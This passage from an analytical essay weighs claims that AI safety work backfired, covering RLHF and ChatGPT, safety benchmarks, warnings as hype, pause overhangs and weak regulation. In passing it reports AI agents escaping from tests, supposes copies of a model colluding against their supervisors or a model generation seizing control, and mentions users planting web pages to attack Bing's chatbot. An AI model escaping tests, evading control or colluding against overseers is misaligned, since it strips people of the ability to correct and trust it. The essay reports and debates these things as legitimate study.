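| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | Willing to accept $10 billion, as 2–5% of the total | About $10 billion |
| Acceleration due to ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the extra money would go to companies trying to build AGI, where each dollar would speed things up three to five times as much. He also worried that more companies would join the race and that regulation would become harder. The last row covers ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures RLHF itself accounts for a month or more.

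Both men made their guesses before most of the investment arrived. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT made that boom start a year early, even an estimate of 16 weeks could be too low. But the size of the boom does not show how much earlier it came. If GPT-4 would have started the boom a few months later anyway, Christiano's estimate could still be about right.

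OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3 that provided some evidence of what a chatbot without RLHF would have been like. They differed mainly in their final training. The older one, text-davinci-002, had learned to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer one was only modestly better. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed other things, such as the data. Since both models were trained using people's ratings, the comparison can show only what reinforcement learning added to those ratings.

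In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became hostile towards users. Habryka took this as evidence that a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. He acknowledged that he was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Three years later, *What just happened?* stated the guess as fact. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, so it faced attacks that ChatGPT did not.

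Hassabis said of Sparrow that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", which is telling because he had expected it to fail. But he was comparing it with "raw networks", not with networks trained on good examples. A commenter offered Character.AI as a counterexample. Its chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on role-play dialogue, though the company may have used RLHF too.

RLHF probably made ChatGPT more popular and so hastened the rush of investment, but by months rather than years. Critics who claim a longer acceleration have to rely on the decision to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 so quickly.

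### The benefits that Marks wants counted

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. In a comment on *What just happened?*, he accepted that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and so sped up investment and capabilities. He said that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change what he works on. But he did not think Ngo had shown that they had made things worse, because Ngo seemed to assume the benefits were close to zero.

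Marks argued that the present situation could be much worse:

- AI systems are now capable enough to do a great deal of damage, and mostly refrain from doing it.
- They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor.
- They are useful for work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating how another AI behaves or helping with alignment research.

He also defended RLHF as a first step. If researchers had gone straight to debate, he said, they could not have told whether the debate was helping or whether the results came entirely from the human ratings. But he gave up one of Christiano's arguments, the claims about overhangs, which seemed to him "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

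All three items on his list are real advantages, but it is harder to say how much credit alignment researchers deserve for them. Marks thinks the advantages come largely from companies building AI out of language models. Without Amodei and Irving, companies might have built more of the kind of agents DeepMind favoured, which learn by reinforcement and don't have to think in words. If so, safety researchers deserve credit for readable reasoning, but also blame for making large language models arrive sooner. If language models would have become dominant at the same time anyway, safety researchers deserve neither the credit nor the blame.

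Ngo replied that many things had indeed gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He declined to add up the benefits and harms because he does not believe anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. His main complaint is that researchers justified nearly everything they did by guessing at this, and that they usually guessed in favour of whatever they already wanted to do. This may be a good reason to distrust them, but Ngo has not tried to establish that alignment research did more harm than good.

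### Problems that companies would have solved anyway

In another reply to Marks, the LessWrong user Raemon argued that companies will eventually fix any fault their customers can see. They have much less reason to work on faults that are hard to notice or explain. In Raemon's view, safety researchers who fix a visible fault early therefore gain little, because the company would have fixed it anyway, and they help the company move faster. Raemon expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless" unless someone has a specific argument to the contrary.

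Suppose, for illustration, that without safety researchers, chatbots would have learned to follow instructions in 2025, and some dangerous capability would have arrived in 2032. With their help, chatbots follow instructions in 2023, and the extra revenue brings the dangerous capability forward to 2030. Either way, people have seven years to study and use obedient chatbots before the dangerous capability arrives. But anyone working on a problem that customers never notice has two fewer years to solve it.

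The example depends on how much the extra revenue speeds up AI development. If it brings the dangerous capability forward by only one month, people gain 23 months with better chatbots and lose one month for everything else. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimate of a few weeks therefore has little reason to accept Raemon's conclusion, unless companies would have made the same improvement within weeks anyway.

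Another commenter objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not obvious enough for the world to stop and wait until it is solved. Companies may work on such a problem and still do too little. The commenter accepted a weaker version of Raemon's argument, that safety researchers make less difference on visible problems than they might think. Marks had similarly said that researchers with no special interest in safety could often do the alignment work on a company's products instead.

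### Measuring the overlap

Whether safety research is also capabilities research can partly be measured. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are simply the more capable ones. For each of 26 chatbot models, they combined the results of 12 capability tests, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects, into one overall score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety test, with 100% meaning a perfect match and 0% meaning no relation.

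Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of conversations that an AI grades in place of a person, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By these measures, "more aligned" meant almost the same as "more capable". One of the paper's authors, commenting on Ngo's essay, said that about half of the safety benchmarks they had tested showed the same pattern.

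The study supports Ngo's complaint that the word "alignment" had become too loose. A company could train a larger model, watch its alignment score rise and announce progress on safety, which the study calls "safetywashing". But the study doesn't show that alignment research made AI more capable. Alignment and capability scores could rise together because larger models please people more, even if nobody did any alignment research. Some of the best models without chatbot training also did better on MT-Bench than many of the chatbots. This helps Christiano's case, because it suggests that the strength of the underlying model mattered a great deal.

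The result also depends on the choice of tests, since about half of the safety benchmarks did not correlate closely with capability. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those of 2026, so the figures can't establish how far safety and capability overlap today.

### Automating alignment research

By 2026 the argument was about AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Ngo says that Anthropic has been pushing hard for this, and suspects that Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper who now works there, has been a major influence. He argues that a model that is good at alignment research will obviously be good at capabilities research too. He can easily imagine that if people had tried this a few years earlier, it would have led to "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer and are much more capable as a result.

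Marks defends a plan in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. The plan works only if no generation seizes control and each is good enough at safety research, and honest enough about it, to keep the next equally trustworthy. Even small improvements in an assistant's reliability are valuable because they improve its work on its successor.

Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close an AI is to taking over, so the plan would seem to be working until it failed. He also thinks copies of one model, all with the same strong personality, might cooperate against the people supervising them.

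Marks and Ngo disagree about scalable oversight. Marks hopes it will make AI useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically, because much of alignment research consists of such tasks. Ngo thinks the difficulty of scoring them may be the next big obstacle to more capable AI, so removing it would repeat the history of RLHF.

If AI sped up alignment and capabilities research equally, whichever would have finished first would still finish first. The danger is that AI will speed up capabilities research more. Marks agrees that AI so far helps much more with tasks whose results are easy to check, and a researcher who wants a higher score on a test can check it immediately. This is a reason to want better oversight, as Marks does, but also to expect capabilities research to advance faster than alignment research until he succeeds in improving oversight.

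Another commenter thought that AI would eventually do most alignment research, perhaps 90% of it. If so, a project could be worthwhile today even if it advanced capabilities more than alignment, because more capable systems would later make up the difference in alignment research. Critics could hardly disprove this argument in advance, and supporters could use it to excuse almost any acceleration. To make it testable, supporters would have to say what automated researchers should have achieved by a certain date, and what the supporters themselves would stop doing if that did not happen.

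### Putting the five questions to the charge

Of the five questions for a backfire claim, the one about mechanism has the best answer here. Few claims about unintended consequences are as well documented. People who worked on these projects have described how RLHF and larger models led to ChatGPT, and the money that followed is on record.

It is harder to say what got worse, and compared with what. One commenter suggested that safety researchers had set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and may have failed at that even if they did some good overall. Another replied that this depends on the baseline. If all of them had worked only on safety, alignment would probably be further ahead at today's level of capability, but if none of them had existed, it would probably be further behind. Only the second comparison can show whether their work was perverse, since the first just shows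 that they could have done better.

Nobody has properly measured the benefits. Christiano and Marks only list them, and Ngo thinks measuring them is hopeless. This makes it hard to say what would prove the overall charge wrong, particularly if every good outcome might be luck. The narrower claim about RLHF is easier to test. A chatbot as successful as ChatGPT, built at about the same time without training on human ratings, would have been strong evidence against it.

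Both sides have changed their minds about details. Ngo withdrew an accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with size, after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. Christiano gave up the idea that debate would work on small models. But his original post, published less than two months after ChatGPT's release, did not mention ChatGPT, although it was the obvious test of his claim that RLHF mattered little to profits. Ngo is right to criticize him for this omission, which makes Christiano's estimate of "a few days" less trustworthy, though it gives no basis for a better estimate.

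## The argument that warnings about AI attracted money and rivals

Few people in AI safety have founded a company or trained a language model, but nearly all of them have warned other people about AI. Critics say that these warnings brought advanced AI closer, and they describe three ways this could have happened:

- Advertising: a product that might end civilization must be very powerful, so talk of danger helps companies sell it.
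- Recruitment: people who hear that AI will transform the world decide to invest in it or build it themselves.
- State rivalry: governments come to believe that AI will decide national power, and race one another to get it.

Each needs its own evidence, because a study of customers reveals little about what persuades a founder or a defence ministry.

### Warnings as advertising

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Companies that hope for record valuations need investors to think their technology is the most powerful in history, and warning that it could cause extinction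 makes it sound extremely powerful.

People who argue this often use the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics who accept a company's boasts about its product but call the result terrible instead of wonderful. VICE applied the idea to AI in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* and admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of such stories.

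*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) illustrates the harm with "emotion AI", software that companies sell as a way to detect people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require the software to work very well. Campaigners then redirected attention to the harm it was actually doing. A law against manipulating whole populations doesn't help someone who loses a job offer because software misread her face.

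Vinsel's criticism depends on the boasts being false, because a person who accurately describes a dangerous product may help to sell it but is not spreading hype. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (October 2026) wrote that the industry's alarms, including its constant fear of losing control, had not come to pass, but by then an OpenAI model had already escaped from a test.

In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour makes the more philosophical argument that a language model has no goals of its own, and that "goal" is only researchers' name for a regularity in its output. He says people who fear AI then treat this regularity as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, some warnings rest on a confusion. But software can break into a computer whether or not it has goals in his sense, and a confused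 warning could sell a product just as effectively as a sound one.

Seymour and Serazio accept that Coxon meant what he said. Others think the warnings are a deliberate trick. Alexander (2026) collected evidence against this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic of the danger among the pioneers of deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company.

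This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they may still have had a commercial effect. The perversity thesis applies only if they are sincere, because a warning meant to raise money does not backfire by raising it.

There is less evidence that warnings of danger help sell AI. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. His examples show people using AI to organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or deal with a eulogy. If fear of extinction attracted ordinary customers, it would probably appear in some of these advertisements. Companies may talk differently to investors.

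A company probably gains more from a reputation for taking danger seriously than from a reputation for being dangerous. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, prominent safety advocates signed a statement attacking its "safety" branding. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), they objected that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They evidently thought the branding was helping Anthropic and were trying to make it less valuable.

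### What experiments on audiences have found

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other ways critics think talk of extinction serves technology companies, such as drawing attention away from problems like copyright and surveillance. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, add that it suits investors, because extinction is not a risk to profits in particular. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about them. This argument overlooks that many of the people giving the warnings want a ban on training more powerful models, which would immediately threaten an AI company's profits.

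The claim about attention is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. The first group read about AI as a threat to human existence, the second about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about what AI might do.

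The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The experiments showed no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the first, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more able to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, those who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, the largest, did not reproduce the drop. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

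So a few headlines about extinction do not make readers forget about bias or job losses. But the experiments can't show whether years of such headlines affect what legislators spend time on or what foundations fund, and Müller and Spielkamp worry mainly about money and political influence.

The experiments also give only a hint about whether warnings advertise AI. Headlines about extinction made AI seem more able to cause a catastrophe, but customers want to know whether it can do useful work, such as accounting. In the second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how powerful they thought AI was, which is more relevant, but their article reports results only on the question of distraction.

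No experiment appears to have tested whether warnings of extinction raise the perceived value of an AI company, or whether they make people more willing to support an AI race. The first question would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could give professional investors the same description of a company, add a warning from its chief executive to half the copies, and ask what a share is worth. Once OpenAI and Anthropic have listed shares, researchers could also check how the prices move after a warning. The results would be harder to interpret, because executives often give warnings when they announce a more capable model, and the model could raise the price by itself.

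### Founders and investors

Landau-Taylor gives the bluntest version of the recruitment argument. In his view, safety advocates convinced software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and the entrepreneurs then built it. He says he foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading figures in the rationalist community why they expected a campaign about the dangers of AGI to help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. One of them ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded. By his account, both agreed that the campaign could plausibly have this effect, and neither argued that its benefits would outweigh the harm.

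He gives two kinds of evidence that it happened. The first is that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended an AI safety conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, signed an open letter there, and helped to found OpenAI months later. The second is a recruiting pipeline in which effective altruists, from 2015, invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences. Leading advocates began to criticize the companies in public only in 2022.

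The pipeline is the stronger evidence because it doesn't require guessing what inspired anyone. The organizers knew companies were there to hire. But Landau-Taylor does not say how many researchers the companies hired this way, or how many would have gone to work on AI anyway.

### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. The signatories, who included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

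This sequence alone does not show that the letter attracted investment. The letter appeared four months after ChatGPT and about a week after GPT-4, which people hailed as a breakthrough on the path to AGI, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Microsoft had already agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Investors could try the products themselves, and they probably learned little from a letter asking companies to stop making better ones. The letter seems to fit the futility thesis better than the perversity thesis.

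Musk started xAI in the same month as the letter. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed this when he signed. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. The same article reports that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the company's Nevada registration is dated 9 March and the letter came out on 22 March. If the registration came first, the letter can't have inspired the company.

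Some people suspect that Musk signed the 2023 letter to make his rivals stop so that he could catch up. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects an older version of this accusation because in 2015 Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial, two years before anyone made the accusation. The survey is right that the gift suggests his early concern was real, but it can't settle what he wanted in 2023. If he did sign to gain time, the letter was a failed competitive tactic rather than a warning that backfired.

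A longer chain of causes is more plausible: fear of AI led Musk to OpenAI, and his failure to win control there led him to xAI. If he had never worried about AI, he might not have entered the field. But by 2023 he also had commercial reasons to want an AI company, and nobody can say which motive mattered more. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he agreed in court that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk", and that xAI had this problem too.

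### *Situational Awareness* and its fund

Argument and money are much more closely connected in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that much more capable systems would soon follow and be hard to control, and that the US government would end up running something like the Manhattan Project to build them before China did.

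Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name as his essays. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that it was managing more than $1.5 billion. The fund bet mainly on companies that stood to gain from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and held stakes in a few start-ups, including Anthropic. Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had never worked as a professional investor. Without the essays, probably no one would have trusted him with that much money.

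It is less clear that the fund sped up AI. When it buys a listed share, the money goes to the previous owner, not to the company, although strong demand for a company's shares makes it easier for that company to raise money later. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay put spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion in early 2025. Even if the fund's entire $1.5 billion had been new money for AI development, it would have added less than 1% to that. The essays could have had a larger effect by persuading other investors, but there is no measure of how many they persuaded.

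*Situational Awareness* is also an odd example of a warning that backfired, because Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to develop advanced AI first, with enough of a lead to use some of it for safety. Readers who bought shares in chip makers were acting on his forecast, and those who called for a national programme were also following his advice. Other advocates, who wanted nobody to race, have reason to regret the essays.

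### Governments

Landau-Taylor's main prediction is that if advocates convince the US government that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, the government will develop AI for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He argues that it has done the same with other powerful technologies in the past hundred years. He expects many of the same researchers to end up in military laboratories, where they will still talk about safety.

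The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, showed signs of the attitude he describes in November 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was five months after *Situational Awareness*, but Altman had made the same comparison in 2015, and a commission set up to monitor China has its own reasons to want the US to stay ahead. Governments also thought AI was important before the warnings of 2023. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* cites a 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that called for national leadership.

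Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, including one by MIRI. They concluded that such texts could narrow the range of policies that governments consider, for example by making AGI seem unavoidable. A close reading can show what a manifesto encourages people to think, but not whether any official read it and acted on it.

Commenters raised several objections to Landau-Taylor's essay on LessWrong. One thought he had exaggerated how many policy groups want to slow AI down, and said that most want openness about AI development, more safety research, groundwork for international agreements, or a slower Chinese programme. Wanting to slow China's programme is a poor defence, because a government that hears China must be held back may well conclude that it is in a race.

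Another commenter argued that government money would help safety more than capabilities, because so little goes to safety now. The commenter put safety spending at $0.1 billion, against the $200 billion for capabilities. On those figures, $10 billion of government money, divided equally, would raise safety spending to 51 times its current level and capabilities spending by only 2.5%. But results don't rise in proportion to spending, and there may not be enough good safety researchers to use the money. A military programme would also be unlikely to divide its budget equally.

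A third commenter thought armed forces might be more careful than start-ups, because they are used to thinking about adversaries and have no tradition of moving fast and breaking things. The commenter did not think the answer was obvious.

If governments do race to develop AI, public demand is unlikely to be the reason. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. They generally put safety ahead of innovation and tended to prefer international collaboration to national control. The experiment did not test the effect of warnings, so it can't show whether they shaped these preferences.

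Landau-Taylor's prediction has not yet been properly tested. It depends on the federal government becoming convinced, and so far most of the American legislation has come from the states.

### Laws and public opinion

By late 2026, much of what safety advocates wanted had also followed the warnings. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois passed a similar law and is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

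AP-NORC (2026) titled its October poll of Americans *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in his statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction.

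An advocate who lists these outcomes as achievements reasons the same way as a critic who lists the investment that followed the pause letter. Both need evidence beyond the order of events, and that evidence is stronger for some outcomes than for others.

The case that safety warnings led to legislation is strongest for California. SB 53 requires companies to consider catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, which safety advocates had warned about for years. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and the senator who wrote it then wrote SB 53. Without these warnings, California might have passed some other AI law, perhaps about bias or deepfakes, but it is hard to believe that it would have passed this one.

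In his statement, Burnham also repeated a specific fear that advocates had spread, but he had other reasons to speak. AI agents had broken out of tests that year, which might have alarmed even an official who had never read Yudkowsky.

The evidence is weakest for public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization. Their research, which included message tests, suggested that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi likewise found that present harms worried people more. Many Americans who think AI is developing too fast may be thinking of their jobs, and would hold that view even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

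The evidence for the claims about money also varies in strength. Emails from the time support the claim that warnings about AI contributed to the founding of OpenAI, as does Altman's later statement that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision. Aschenbrenner's essays directly attracted investors to his fund. The only evidence that the pause letter drew in the hundreds of billions that went into AI afterward is the timing, and ChatGPT is a much better explanation.

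The claim that warnings about AI helped to produce SB 53, based on who sponsored its predecessor, rests on much the same kind of evidence as the claim that fear of AI helped to create OpenAI. An advocate or critic who accepts one claim should therefore accept the other. The law's value depends partly on whether such rules slow AI down or speed it up.

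## The argument that safety rules and pauses make matters worse

Someone who says that safety rules would backfire has to show that the rules would make AI arrive sooner or be more dangerous when it arrives. Most critics of AI regulation say instead that it would cost too much or slow progress down. These are not perversity arguments, because many supporters of the rules want AI to slow down.

Critics give several reasons for thinking that safety rules and pauses make matters worse. Some say a pause would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Others say weak rules would encourage some companies to neglect safety, or that safety measures only postpone a disaster until AI is powerful enough to make it far worse. Many add that companies would move their work abroad.

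### Pauses and overhangs

The worry about a sudden jump is a worry about an overhang, the store of unused potential that Christiano mentioned when he defended RLHF. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already discussing the idea in 2008. As an argument against a pause, it goes like this:

1. A pause stops companies from training more powerful models, but chipmakers go on making chips and researchers go on having ideas.
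2. When the pause ends, companies use everything that has accumulated at once.
3. Capability therefore jumps, and people have less time to adapt than if it had risen steadily.

Whether AI also arrives sooner depends on the size of the jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power used in the largest training run doubles every year, and that a dangerous capability appears at 16 units. A pause holds the largest run at 1 unit from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029. The table shows the largest run possible at the start of each year.

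| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Danger arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2031 |
| Pause, then a small jump | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2032 |
| Pause, then progress catches up | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2031 |
| Pause, then progress overtakes | 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 2030 |

Progress catches up if companies have as many chips in 2029 as they would have had without the pause. Researchers then gain no extra time, and they never get to study a model of size 2 before they face one of size 4. The resulting AI may be less safe, even though it arrives no sooner.

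For progress to overtake the original path, companies must be able to use twice as much computing power in 2029 as they would have used without the pause. Idle chips alone can't provide this, because a chip left unused for two years doesn't save up calculations for later. Somebody would have to build extra chips because of the pause, or spend the money saved during it on a much larger training run. A government preparing for the end of the pause might do so. But companies that can't train larger models also have less reason to buy chips, and if they bought fewer, the pause would delay the danger.

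A pause could also end gradually. If regulators let the largest training run at most double in size each year from 2029, there would be no jump and the two-year delay would last. Regulators would have to keep enforcing the limit while companies had the chips to exceed it.

### Ngo's "bottleneck of the gaps"

The same reasoning can justify speeding AI up. If holding back now causes a jump later, pushing ahead now should leave less room for one. Christiano applied this to spending as well as to RLHF, and wrote that he would much rather the training run for a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If nobody could ever spend more than $100 billion on a training run, a company already spending $10 billion could suddenly increase its spending only tenfold, while one spending $1 billion could increase it a hundredfold.

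Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that people in AI safety have used this argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI. They have made it for better algorithms, more investment, public understanding of AI and getting more out of existing models, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If all of these speed up, little is left to limit it. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the supposed limit is always whatever safety advocates have not yet decided to work on.

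The best remaining candidate is the supply of chips, which is hard to increase quickly. Ngo thinks this is failing too. Investment in AI has grown enormously, and Aschenbrenner's fund has put $400 million into easing a bottleneck in chip production. Several safety researchers, including Christiano, also now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If they are right, using up spare hardware early brought that moment closer without protecting anyone. Ngo does not expect such a singularity himself, but he argues that people who do can't also defend their earlier work as a way to reduce the hardware overhang.

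Ngo's simplest objection is that progress takes time, so work done earlier usually lets people do more later. A supporter of the overhang argument therefore has to identify a particular limit that will hold. This objection is convincing against overhangs as a general excuse for acceleration. It does not rule out a jump caused by a badly designed pause, and a pause that restricted training while chip factories ran at full speed would be the most likely to cause one. No government has imposed such a pause, so its effect can't be measured.

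### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study rules that set a minimum level of safety. Their mathematical model has three participants: a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They act in this order:

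1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the general model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still.
5. The product earns revenue, and a safer product earns more.

In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the two companies share the revenue equally, each earns half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds. Each stops at 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than it earns. Together they reach a safety level of 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

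Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can now add no safety and leave the specialist to do everything. The specialist spends 0.2401 to reach 0.49 and receives 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer spends nothing and also receives 0.245, which is more than its earlier profit, while safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

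Without the rule, the developer would lose by doing this, because the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 and the developer would receive 0.125. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up for the developer's neglect.

Applying the same formulas to other rules, still with equal shares, gives these results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
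| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A very weak rule changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. In this example, rules between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire, and one just above 0.375 does the most damage. A rule at or above 0.50 can't backfire, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as before.

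The strong rules on both companies double the level of safety and raise each company's profit to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to do more, but neither could rely on the other's promise. The law makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

This argument concludes that certain rules make AI less safe, not that they make it arrive sooner. Those rules set a weak minimum for specialists alone, whereas the state laws that followed the warnings about AI apply mainly to the developers of the largest general models. The policy most likely to have this effect is regulating the uses of AI and leaving the general models alone, which critics of those laws sometimes prefer.

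The model also assumes that a specialist can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. A medical software company can check an AI system's advice to patients, but it can do nothing about a system that escapes during testing, before any specialist has received it.

### What a model can prove

Hirschman discussed the same kind of reasoning in his 1988 lecture, using the minimum wage as an example. Economists had often argued that if the law raises wages, employers will hire fewer people, so workers' total income may fall. Suppose 100 people earn $10 an hour and a new law raises this to $12. If employers keep 90 of them, total pay rises from $1,000 to $1,080 an hour. If they keep only 80, it falls to $960, and the law has a perverse effect on workers' income.

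Hirschman replied that this result is not certain. Higher pay might make workers more productive, for instance, so employers might want to keep more of them. But he noticed that the mere possibility of a perverse result "makes for a powerful debating point", which someone is bound to raise whenever the policy comes up.

A model like this shows that a perverse effect is possible and under what conditions, but finding out how often it happens requires evidence about real employers. Laufer and colleagues go beyond possibility by proving that, in their basic model, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. They also found the effect in simulations that added the product's performance. These results show which rules could backfire, but not how often regulators choose one of them or whether real developers respond by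 cutting their spending on safety.

Researchers could test this by comparing how much developers spend on safety before and after a rule on specialists takes effect, ideally with similar developers that the rule does not affect as a comparison group. Until someone does this, the model is more useful for designing a rule than for arguing against having one.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more sweeping argument, which would count against most attempts to prevent AI from failing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. The three philosophers argue that AI could be in the same position:

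1. *Certain failure:* AI will at some point fail disastrously, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse:* the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
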